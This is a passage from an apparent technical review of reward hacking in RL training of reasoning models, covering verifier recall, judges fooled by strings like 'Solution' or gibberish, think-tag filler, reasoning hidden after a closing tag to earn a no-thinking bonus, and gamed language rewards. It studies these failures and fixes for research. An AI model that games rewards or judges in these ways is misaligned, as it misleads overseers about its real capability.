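The researchers fixed this by keeping the process reward at full weight until update 20 and then reducing it to zero by update 30. The overall score rose to 0.447, and only 6.2% of attempts ran out of budget. Most of the advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest task, which averaged more than 60 turns. The two methods were about equal on the three shorter tasks. The result suggests that process rewards are most useful early in training, while the policy is learning reasonable habits, and most dangerous after that. But the researchers chose the interval after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a team starting on a new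 task would not know in advance when to switch the judge off.

### What rule-based verifiers miss

Model-based verifiers exist because rule-based ones reject many correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, May 2025) measured how many. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets that open projects train on, collected two responses to each question, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses as right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 examples, which also included some science questions, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

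They then tested three popular rule-based verifiers on the responses from one strong reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was about 99% or higher. Recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, was lower, at 92% to 95% on the MATH dataset. On Skywork-OR1, a harder collection, recall was 78% for the verifier that comes with the training library VERL, which mostly compares text, and 86% and 88% for the other two, which can interpret mathematical notation. The verifiers typically rejected correct answers such as 45° where the reference was π/4, or a binomial coefficient written out as a product.

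Recall also fell as the model being checked got stronger, because problems that only strong models solve tend to have answers with many equivalent forms. On a set of general science questions, the three verifiers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

When the verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer, training pushes the policy away from a valid solution. If all eight responses to a question are correct and the verifier rejects one for its notation, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. The policy can learn which notation the verifier accepts. This is harmless when the answer is a number, but it can't help with questions whose reference answers follow no fixed format.

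Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which rules check each answer first and a small language model reviews only the answers they reject. The model can correct false rejections but can't overturn acceptances, so the only new mistakes it can make are undeserved rewards, the kind of mistake a policy can learn to exploit.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR dataset with different verifiers and compared average scores on six maths benchmarks. The base model scored 41.0%. Training with rules alone raised the score to 55.0%, and training with a hybrid of rules and a learned judge raised it to 57.3%. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier, and it added 25.7% to the training time.

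### A more accurate judge that was easier to fool

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter judge on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But using it as a reward produced a best score of only 55.6%, barely above the score with the rules.

To find out why, the researchers compared the training reward with an "oracle reward" from GPT-4o. At each checkpoint, they had the policy answer 1,000 sampled training questions and asked GPT-4o to judge the answers. The two rewards stayed close with the rules and with the untrained judge, but diverged after about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge. The training reward surged, and the oracle reward fell steeply towards the end of the run. The 55.6% comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it leaves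 out most of the damage.

Most of the policy's exploits were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. The judge marked both as equivalent to the reference answer.

The failure recurred on other data. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged at about step 400, and the policy scored 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with rules. On the science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the final model scored slightly below the untrained one on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Huang and colleagues also used another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier, as the second stage of the hybrid in both settings. It outperformed the rules each time, and they saw no sign of hacking.

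Huang and colleagues next attacked the judges directly, with 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of misleading prefixes, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, from 21.7% to 35.0%. But it had lowered the success rate of gibberish, one of the two tricks that the policy went on to use, from 20.8% to 10.6%. Stray symbols fooled the untrained judge 23.6% of the time, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. They suggest that the policy was too weak to find it, which is not entirely convincing because the same base model did find it in the fine-tuned judge. Chance may have played a part, because a policy can be rewarded for a trick only after stumbling on it. Also, only the fine-tuned judge saw the original question in its prompt, and other experiments suggest that this matters a great deal.

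The most robust judges in these tests were two versions of xVerify. Huang and colleagues call them discriminative verifiers, meaning that they give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Across the main categories of attack, fake answers fooled them at most 1.1% of the time. The researchers also trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version as the judge in the hybrid. The gap between training reward and oracle reward never exceeded 0.004, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was still at its highest, 21.7%, at step 550. They think judges that write out their reasoning are easier to fool because a fake answer can influence that reasoning.

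This seems to contradict two earlier papers. The Kimi team found that a judge that reasons was much more accurate than one that outputs a number, and Cheng and colleagues hoped that process models that write out their assessments would resist hacking better. But the Kimi team measured accuracy on ordinary responses, which is evidently a poor guide to robustness. PURE's process model had a different weakness, since it had no reference answer and could not see the end of the response. A direct verdict may be safe only when the judge has a reference answer to compare with.

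### Large judges that accept a single word

In July 2025, researchers at Tencent and several universities reported an independent case in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). While they were training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, the policy's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked these correct even though it had been given the reference answer.

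They tested ten such strings, including a colon and a blank space, on twelve judges and five sets of questions. Averaged across all strings and question sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of them as correct answers, LLaMA3-70B 80.6%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" 88.6% of the time, so a policy that solves a smaller share of those problems would get more reward from that judge by always answering "Solution".

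Larger judges were not safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined few false acceptances with good judgment, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion model's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

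Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average dropped from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and to zero on two other maths sets. Huang and colleagues normally showed untrained judges only the two answers, which probably explains why they found the same model almost impossible to fool, with success rates of 1.3% or less in the main categories. Outside mathematics the results were mixed. Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one set of general questions, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. A judge also often needs the question to interpret answers of this kind.

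Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 responses that were cut to their first sentence and labeled "no". The 7-billion-parameter model accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average, and its agreement with human judges was as good as GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning can evidently make a judge easier or harder to fool, depending on whether its training data includes the empty responses that a policy might produce. It is encouraging that the ten strings did not appear in that data, but a fixed list is a much weaker test than a policy in training, which can produce millions of responses.

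GPT-4o's weakness also affects the HKUST results, where it served as the oracle. If it sometimes accepts an empty answer, the oracle reward is too high exactly when the policy is cheating, so the true gap was probably wider than the one Huang and colleagues plotted.

### Where rules fail and a strong judge is worth having

Rules are not the better choice everywhere. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (March 2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues at Meta and two universities tested verifiers on problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and other objects with many equivalent forms. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets, using three verifiers for each. The scores below are averages over maths and science benchmarks, on which the base model scored 13.31%.

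| Verifier | DeepScaleR (mostly numbers) | Principia Collection (complex answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules (math-verify) | 28.67% | 16.30% |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.93% | 9.54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general model from OpenAI | 30.45% | 31.80% |

On DeepScaleR, the choice between rules and a learned judge hardly mattered. On the complex answers, rules gave the policy very little to learn from, and training with the small fine-tuned judge cut its accuracy on the 2024 examination from 12.5% before training to 0.42%. The same judge, general-verifier, did well in the HKUST runs, where rules checked answers first. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. A collapse that deep looks more like hacking than noise, although benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell.

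GPT-OSS-120B succeeded as a judge, but it had also written the Principia problems and supplied the reference answers by majority vote, so it was judging responses against its own answers. The improvement was still real, because it carried over to competition problems written by other people, which had numerical answers.

### How long the learned rewards held

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, many times more than any of these runs, but steps are a poor unit for comparison because batch sizes differ. R1-Zero and PURE sampled 512 responses per step, while the HKUST and Meta runs sampled 8,192. The table converts steps to responses, assuming each reported step is one full batch.

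| Learned reward | Study | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Process model, summed | Cheng and colleagues | Collapse at step 25, after about 13,000 responses |
| Process model, minimum | Cheng and colleagues | Hacking at step 270, after about 138,000 responses |
| Fine-tuned judge after rules | Huang and colleagues | Hacking at about step 450 on DeepScaleR, after 3.7 million responses |
| Discriminative judge after rules | Huang and colleagues | No hacking by step 550, or 4.5 million responses |
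| GPT-OSS-120B alone | Aggarwal and colleagues | Best scores, in runs of up to 1,000 steps, or 8.2 million responses |

The evidence largely supports DeepSeek's warning that process reward models "inevitably" lead to reward hacking. PURE's policies hacked them early in every run that had no other reward. In the video-editing runs, even a full outcome reward did not prevent hacking when the process reward's weight stayed constant. "Inevitably" is still too strong, because a tenth of the reference answers kept PURE's standard mixture stable, and gradually lowering the process reward's weight fixed most of the video-editing runs. In both cases, however, the process reward was useful only alongside a more trustworthy reward.

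The later claim that language models with a reference answer resist hacking well needs more qualification. The 72-billion-parameter judge and the fine-tuned judge both had reference answers, and both accepted nonsense. The fine-tuned judge is especially worrying because it looked sound for millions of responses, so a shorter run would have missed the failure. The discriminative judge might likewise be hacked if training ran for another thousand steps or used a stronger policy.

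Rules were a reasonable choice for R1-Zero. In the HKUST and Meta comparisons, using rules instead of a learned judge lowered scores by about two points where most answers were numbers, and DeepSeek did not have to run a judge or monitor it for hacking. The Principia results show the limits of this approach, because a verifier that rejects most correct answers is nearly useless for training even though it is safe from hacking.

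## Writing the format reward, and how models satisfied it without reasoning

A rule-based verifier has to find an answer before checking it, which is easiest if the policy always puts the answer in the same place. DeepSeek's format reward encouraged this and also separated the reasoning from the answer. But checking for tags doesn't evaluate the text between them, and several projects found that their models learned to produce well-formatted responses with little or no reasoning in the place meant for it.

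### Seven behaviours in Logic-RL

In February 2025, Xie and colleagues published an unusually specific list of such behaviours from their work on Logic-RL. In one of their puzzles, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave making a true statement, which is impossible, so Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. A program generates the puzzles so that each has exactly one solution. The training puzzles had three to seven people, so a blind guess has a 1 in 8 chance of being right on the smallest puzzles and a 1 in 128 chance on the largest.

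The prompt told the model to reason between think tags and then state between answer tags who was a knight and who was a knave. Regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, checked that a response had this structure. Under an early version of the rules, the researchers repeatedly saw the policy:

- skip the think section and answer directly
- put its reasoning inside the answer tags
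- guess several times without proper reasoning
- add irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- write a correct answer in a form the code could not extract
- return to thinking after it had already given an answer
- fill the think section by repeating the question, or with a phrase such as "thinking process here"

Xie and colleagues call all seven behaviours reward hacking, but not all of them fit the definition used here. The last is the clearest example of hacking, because a pattern that only requires some text between the think tags will accept a copy of the question. The trick may have come from the prompt, which illustrates the format with the words "reasoning process here". Repeated guessing is also a hack if the code accepted any of the guesses. A correct answer that the code can't read is closer to the opposite of a hack, because the policy misses reward it should have received. The nonsense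 may have been a side effect, if the early rules neither rewarded nor penalised it.

The researchers revised the rules as they noticed each problem. The final version requires each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, which rules out going back to thinking after the answer. It also requires a readable conclusion and "genuine reasoning" in the think section. Code can easily count tags, but genuine reasoning is much harder to describe as a pattern, and if a program rejects a known filler phrase, the policy can find another. The researchers recommend ending the prompt with the opening think tag, so that every response begins inside the think section.

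The final reward adds a format score to an answer score:

| Response | Format score | Answer score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed, correct | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Well formed, wrong | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Well formed, no readable answer | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Malformed, no readable answer | −1 | −2 | −3 |

A policy that starts with malformed responses can gain 2.5 of the 6 available points by fixing its tags and guessing. Lucky guesses raise the average reward slightly more, to about −0.06 on puzzles with three people and −0.47 on puzzles with seven. Solving the puzzles earns much more, but guessing is the easiest improvement for a model that can't yet solve them, and the reward curve will climb steeply while the model learns nothing about logic.

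The trained model evidently did learn some logic. Its accuracy on puzzles with eight people, which never appeared in training, rose from 1% to 67%, while a random guess would be right once in 256 attempts. Xie and colleagues describe their final reward as "nearly unhackable". That seems fair for these puzzles, where guessing rarely works and every answer has the same simple form, but the same rules would be much easier to exploit on a multiple-choice dataset.

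### Why a small format weight may not help

Under GRPO, making the format reward small often fails to keep accuracy dominant, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. This can happen even when a correct answer is worth 1 and well-formed tags are worth only 0.2.

Write the reward for response i as aᵢ + w fᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, fᵢ is 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise, and w is the format weight. If every answer in the group is wrong, only the format term varies, and the advantage is

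$$A_i = \frac{w f_i - w\,\operatorname{mean}(f)}{w\,\operatorname{std}(f)} = \frac{f_i - \operatorname{mean}(f)}{\operatorname{std}(f)}$$

The weight cancels. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong, and two of the responses are well formed and earn 0.2. The mean reward is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so each of the two gets an advantage of (0.2 − 0.05) / 0.087, or +1.73. Two correct answers among eight get exactly the same advantage when accuracy is the only reward. Cutting the format weight to 0.02 would change nothing. (Most code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only if the weight is tiny too.)

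Such groups are common on hard questions. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, all eight responses are wrong in 66% of groups. Similarly, if it solves a question 95% of the time, all eight are right in 66% of groups, and any difference in format then determines which correct answers are reinforced.

The weight does matter in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The table shows a group of eight responses, two with correct answers and four with the tags. It assumes the verifier can also read answers outside the tags.

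| Response | Number | Advantage, weight 0.2 | Advantage, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with tags | 1 | +1.91 | +1.89 |
| Correct, without tags | 1 | +1.46 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, with tags | 3 | −0.34 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, without tags | 3 | −0.79 | −1.13 |

When the format and correctness rewards have equal weights, GRPO reinforces a well-formatted wrong answer exactly as much as a badly formatted correct one. If the format reward's weight is 0.2 instead, GRPO makes well-formatted wrong answers less likely, as intended.

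The weight also matters if the algorithm does not divide by each group's standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO. The two tidy responses in the all-wrong group would then get an advantage of 0.15, a fifth of the 0.75 that two correct answers would get. Logic-RL used REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that normalises over the whole batch, so its scores mostly kept their relative sizes across questions. Open-R1, whose experience with format weights is described in a later section, used GRPO.

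Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the same point about secondary rewards in general, such as rewards for brevity, in an appendix to *EFRame*. When every response in a group is wrong, one can still gain by being shorter than the others. They argue that this adds irreversible noise to training and leads to reward hacking, so they use a single right-or-wrong reward wherever possible. The appendix illustrates how the harm could arise but includes no comparison run to measure its size.

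The harm probably depends on how long the policy takes to master the tags, because the format reward has no effect after that. A brief period of learning tags from unsolved questions may be harmless if the check is sound, but if filler can pass the check, that period trains the policy at full strength to write filler on the questions that most need reasoning.

EFRame's main method reduces the problem in another way. It first samples five responses per question, and if all five are wrong, it samples 20 more at a higher temperature, which makes the responses more varied. At a 5% success rate per attempt, five attempts include a correct answer 23% of the time and 20 attempts 64% of the time, before any benefit from the extra variety. When the extra sampling finds a correct answer, the accuracy reward again differs between responses.

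### Two models trained on format alone

Training on nothing but a format reward shows most directly what the reward teaches. Two such experiments had opposite results.

A small 2026 experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO, using 100 school-level maths problems from GSM8K. The model was rewarded for putting an answer in the requested tags, whether or not the answer was correct. The share of responses with the tags rose from 0.438 to 0.968 within 20 steps and reached 1.000 by step 60. Accuracy, judged by the last number in the response, fell from 0.228 to 0.060 in the first 20 steps and ended at 0.025. The experiment used one random seed and only 50 test problems, but a fall of this size is unlikely to be noise.

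By the definitions used here, the lost accuracy is an unrewarded side effect, because the policy did what the format reward measured and that reward did not depend on correct arithmetic. Two companion runs support this interpretation. When the policy earned reward only for accuracy, the share of tagged responses fell from 0.390 to 0.062. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and tagging from 0.390 to 0.838. The cancelled weights in all-wrong groups therefore did not stop accuracy from improving in this run, although it was short and the problems were fairly easy.

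In the other experiment, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave a reward of 1 to any response with something inside a box, the usual notation for a final answer in mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 went up. A co-author's May 2025 post on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives the gain as 19.8 points. The June version of the paper gives 13.8 points after 300 steps, compared with 29.1 for training on correct answers.

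To explain the gain, Shao and colleagues looked at how the model solved problems. Before training, it wrote Python code in 325 of its 500 responses and predicted the code's output, although it had no way to run it. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. After 150 steps of the format reward, 466 responses contained code, and overall accuracy had risen from 49.4% to 71.4%, or 110 more correct answers. Their percentages for each group of questions imply that 83 of the 110 came from questions where the model had switched from plain language to code.

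They tested this explanation by changing the reward. When the reward required a box and no Python, it no longer improved the model. Starting each response with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Most of the skill was therefore already in the model, and the format reward made the model use it more often. It is less clear why a reward for boxes would favour code. The model's coded solutions may have reached a final answer more reliably, while responses that rambled or repeated themselves never produced a box.

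The two results are compatible because GRPO reinforces whole responses, so a format reward makes the required format more likely along with whatever else tends to appear in responses that use it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to end a worked solution with a box, so rewarding the box also reinforced working through the problem. The 0.5-billion-parameter model used the requested tags less than half the time, and the easiest way to use them every time may have been to stop working through the problem. Its accuracy fell as its use of the tags rose, which is consistent with this explanation but not enough to confirm it.

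A third model supports the explanation that the format reward helps or harms depending on which habit training reinforces. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote code in 98% of its responses, but those responses were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for responses without code. Training with the format reward alone lowered its accuracy. When Shao and colleagues also required responses to contain no Python, its accuracy rose 8.9 points.

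Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B may not have kept all of its early gain from the format reward. A gain of 13.8 points at step 300 means an accuracy of 63.2%, about eight points below the figure at step 150. None of the other four rewards with figures for both steps shows a similar drop. Training on correct answers, for example, gave 78.2% at step 150 and 78.5% at step 300. If the two format figures come from the same run, the policy may have begun to find easier ways to fill a box after the early improvement ended.

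The format-only gain on MATH-500 also says little about how well the model would reason on new problems. Random rewards raised the same model's score by 21.4 points, so the format result is part of a wider question about why Qwen models improve under such rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, lists contamination among three competing explanations and treats the question as open. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that rewards unrelated to reasoning, including format-only rewards, lead the model to retrieve memorised answers. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which postdates the model's training data, Shao and colleagues found that every reward other than the one for correct answers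 changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Strict penalties, and no format reward at all

In SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng and colleagues compared a strict format rule with their usual accuracy-only reward. Under the strict rule, any response without the required format, such as a boxed final answer, received a reward of −1. Llama-3.1-8B's responses then rapidly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. The researchers blame the penalty for discouraging correct attempts by a model that could not yet follow the format.

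Suppose one of eight responses has a wrong answer in a box and gets a reward of 0, while the other seven have no box and get −1, although two of them are correct. GRPO gives the boxed wrong answer an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer −0.38, so training moves the policy away from its only correct solutions. The reward is badly specified, but this is not reward hacking, because the policy never finds an easy way to collect the points.

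The result for Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain. The model followed the format from the start, so the penalty should rarely have applied, yet late in training its accuracy fell and its responses became much shorter. Perhaps the penalty made long attempts risky, because a response that reaches the token limit before its final box gets −1 under the strict rule, instead of the 0 that any failure gets under the usual rule. Zeng and colleagues don't test this explanation. They recommend keeping answers easy to verify and otherwise leaving the model free to explore.

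*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also left out the format reward. Its prompt specifies think tags, answer tags and a box, and ends with the opening think tag. The code extracts the text between the answer tags and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format is therefore required to earn the accuracy reward but earns nothing by itself. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so well-formatted answers have no advantage over badly formatted ones.

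The policy still learned the format quickly. The Qwen2.5 base models often produced well-formed responses before training, and each correct answer in the right place reinforced the tags along with the solution. Sampling 64 responses per question also helped. If a policy produces a correct, readable answer 1% of the time, a group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one, compared with 8% for a group of eight. A model that almost never used the tags would learn little from this design, because the verifier would miss most of its correct answers.

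Hu and colleagues write that complicated reward functions "could leave potential room for reward hacking", based on preliminary experiments they do not describe. Their own minimal design stops models from earning points for formatting alone, but they overstate its effect when they say elsewhere that it leaves no room for reward hacking. The reward ignores the think section, so a lucky guess or an exploited verifier error would still earn points, just as it would in Logic-RL. The project made lucky guesses less likely by removing multiple-choice questions.

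Training can also change the answer format without a format reward, and this can distort evaluation. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released models with their base models on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Four of the pairs, all with about 7 billion parameters, showed a clear gain to analyse. The trained models in these pairs came from SimpleRL-Zoo or an earlier project by the same group. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with answer-reading code from public repositories, much of which looks for a box first, and once with a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

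The public code measured an average gain of 22.5 points, and the more flexible program measured 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain came from where the models wrote their answers. The estimate was 77% when language models that shared no code with Lyu's program read the responses instead. In one case, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B" and the trained model put B in a box. Code that read only boxes marked the base model wrong. Among readable outputs in the wider comparison, the share with a box rose from 26.6% in base models to 58.3% in trained ones.

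This is a measurement error, since none of these models trained on the benchmarks. The effect was close to zero on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where base models already used boxes almost every time, and nearly absent for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied some of the code to benchmarks its developers had not used it for, so the 82% does not apply directly to published scores. Still, a reward that credits only answers written in one place can teach a policy to write them there, and on a benchmark scored the same way, that change will look like better reasoning.

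### Paying a model to skip its reasoning

By 2026, some projects were rewarding an empty think section. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on easy questions, so researchers began to train hybrid models that decide for each question whether to think at length. A common method gives a correct answer a higher reward if the model skipped the thinking. This creates an incentive for the policy to appear to skip the reasoning.

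*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. The prompt ends with the opening think tag, and the reward code classifies a response as "non-thinking" if it starts with the closing tag. The policy can therefore write the closing tag and then reason at length in the space meant for the solution. In one example from AutoThink, an earlier hybrid model, the response closes the think section at once, reasons with phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and later writes the closing tag again. It reaches the correct answer and earns the higher reward.

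On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the non-thinking responses of AutoThink's first-stage model averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking responses averaged 11,976, so non-thinking mode saved very little. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the policy earned a bonus meant for saving computation without saving much.

In the version of the reward that Gan and colleagues tested, a thinking response gets 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and a non-thinking response gets 2 if correct and −1 if wrong. If p is the chance of a correct answer after full reasoning, a model that reasons in the proper place gets an average reward of p. If it reasons after the closing tag, the response is scored as non-thinking and the average is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is higher whenever p is above one half. The incentive to cheat therefore grows as the model improves, and it is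 strongest on questions the model usually gets right.

One possible way to keep models from hiding reasoning in non-thinking responses is to limit the length of those responses. An earlier method called AdaptThink used the same limit for all questions. But a full chain of reasoning about an easy question can be shorter than a plain solution to a hard one, so a limit low enough to catch hidden reasoning on easy questions can also penalise honest answers to hard ones.

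Gan and colleagues limit the length of non-thinking responses, with a separate limit for each question. The limit is twice the average length of the solutions that follow the think section in thinking responses to the same question, or 1,000 tokens if none of the sampled responses used thinking. Those solutions should contain little further reasoning because the model has already done it in the think section. A non-thinking response over the limit gets a reward of −2 even if it is correct. In one of their examples, the model used 10,616 tokens to think about a counting problem and 734 for the solution. If that solution were typical, the limit would be 1,468 tokens, far too few to fit the same reasoning into a non-thinking response.

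They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO, once with the limit and once without it, and measured how often non-thinking responses contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", averaged over three maths benchmarks.

| Training step | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

The word count is a useful check because the reward never used it. The problem can also appear late, and by that measure a run stopped at step 100 would have shown almost no sign of it. A list of words will miss some reasoning, but the response lengths support the same conclusion. With the limit, non-thinking responses averaged 837 tokens over five benchmarks, compared with 5,876 for AutoThink's first stage and 2,570 for its final stage.

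Accuracy over the five benchmarks rose from 37.0% for the original model to 41.0%, and the average response shrank from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Most of that reduction came from shorter reasoning rather than from skipping it. The trained model skipped reasoning on 1.7% of attempts at the 2024 examination and on no more than 29.4% of attempts at any benchmark. When it did reason, its responses averaged 6,736 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way skipped reasoning more often, on up to 58.3% of attempts at one benchmark. It used about half as many tokens as before, and its accuracy rose slightly.

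Thinkless, another hybrid method, had even fewer disguised responses. It first fine-tuned the model on about 2 million examples to teach it the format of its two modes, compared with 40,000 problems for reinforcement learning. The per-question limit achieves much of the same effect without that fine-tuning because it measures length, which the designers wanted to reduce. A model can still collect the bonus by reasoning briefly after the closing tag, but it has then saved most of the tokens.

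## Deciding whether to reward a single language

A format reward controls where the reasoning goes but not what language it is in. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning, which made its responses harder to read. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that the base model's training data may be the cause, since most of it was in those two languages.

By the definitions used here, this language mixing is an unrewarded side effect. R1-Zero's reward code checked only the final answer and the tags, so a derivation half in Chinese received the same reward as one entirely in English. Mixing also didn't bring the policy any undeserved reward, because a correct answer deserves the reward whatever language the derivation is in.

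Language can still affect the reward indirectly. If a policy solves more problems when it reasons in English, the accuracy reward will reinforce English along with the correct answers, even on questions written in Ukrainian. That isn't a hack either, because the policy really is solving more problems, but stopping it from reasoning in English on those questions may lower its accuracy.

### Counting words in the right language

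DeepSeek tried to remove the mixing from R1 in several ways. It filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the fine-tuning data and had DeepSeek-V3 translate the reasoning in the first examples into the language of the question. During reinforcement learning, it also added a language consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

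The language reward counts only the words in the chain of reasoning. Suppose an English question gets a response with 400 words of reasoning, 40 of them Chinese. The language reward is 360/400, or 0.9. DeepSeek added this directly to the other rewards, so if the answer is correct and the tags are in order, the total is 1 + 1 + 0.9 = 2.9. A correct response entirely in English gets 3.0 and a wrong one gets 2.0, so a correct answer with some foreign words still scores higher than a wrong answer without any.

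As with format rewards, GRPO can magnify a small difference. If all eight responses to a question are correct and well formed, but one contains even a single Chinese word, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the only wrong answer in a group would get.

DeepSeek tested the language reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The model's language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable in the two runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output more readable.

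A reward aimed at language mixing was enough to stop it, which supports calling the mixing a side effect. The result also complicates DeepSeek's explanation, because mixing grew during reinforcement learning even though DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of this model's fine-tuning data. The base model's data may explain which languages appear, but reinforcement learning evidently made mixing more common.

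The test doesn't show how much the language reward lowered R1's performance. R1-Zero outscored the finished R1 on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%, but the two models also differed in their fine-tuning, so the language reward may explain little of the gap.

### How a policy can game a language reward

DeepSeek used the language consistency reward as a proxy for readable reasoning, but it measures only the share of words in the target language. With English as the target, gibberish made of English words scores 1.0. With Chinese as the target, a clear explanation that borrows the English word "undefined" scores less.

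A policy can game the formula by padding its response. If the policy in the example above added 400 words of English filler, its score would rise from 0.9 to 0.95 without removing any of the 40 Chinese words. A policy can also write almost nothing, since three English words score 1.0. The accuracy reward discourages such short responses on problems that need reasoning, but not on questions the policy never solves, as with the format reward.

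Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, report that a model gamed a language-consistency reward when they reproduced M-Thinker, a method from *Think Natively* (2025) that trains models to reason in the language of the question. M-Thinker rewards language consistency and also rewards reasoning that matches the model's reasoning in English, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. In the reproduction, a language detector classified each response as a whole, and the policy learned to write reasoning with many English and Chinese words and just enough of the target language to pass.

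Wang and colleagues exposed the problem by classifying each line of reasoning separately. They counted an answer only if it was correct and enough of its lines were in the target language. When they raised the required share from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's score fell from 38.2% to 22.9%. The score of a model trained with a similar whole-response check but no reward for matching English reasoning fell less, from 31.6% to 27.2%.

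This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the policy collected a reward for reasoning in one language while using several. The comparison suggests that a coarse detector did limited harm by itself, but that the second reward encouraged the policy to keep using its strongest languages. However, Wang and colleagues were comparing M-Thinker with their own method, and the original M-Thinker may have behaved differently. Checking each line is only a partial fix, since a line can mix languages and still pass.

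Foreign words can have a different cause when a model judges the prose. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained directly on their own judgments of their stories inserted non-English tokens, and calls this reward hacking. Its printed example has a string of symbols where a noun should be. If such tokens raised the score, the policy was exploiting a flaw in the judge. R1-Zero could not have exploited such a flaw, because no model judged its prose.

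### Whether mixing helps a model reason

Logic-RL, which trained a Qwen model on logic puzzles, provided early evidence that mixing languages is harmful. Responses containing certain foreign words generally earned lower answer rewards than responses without them. Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability" and recommended penalizing it.

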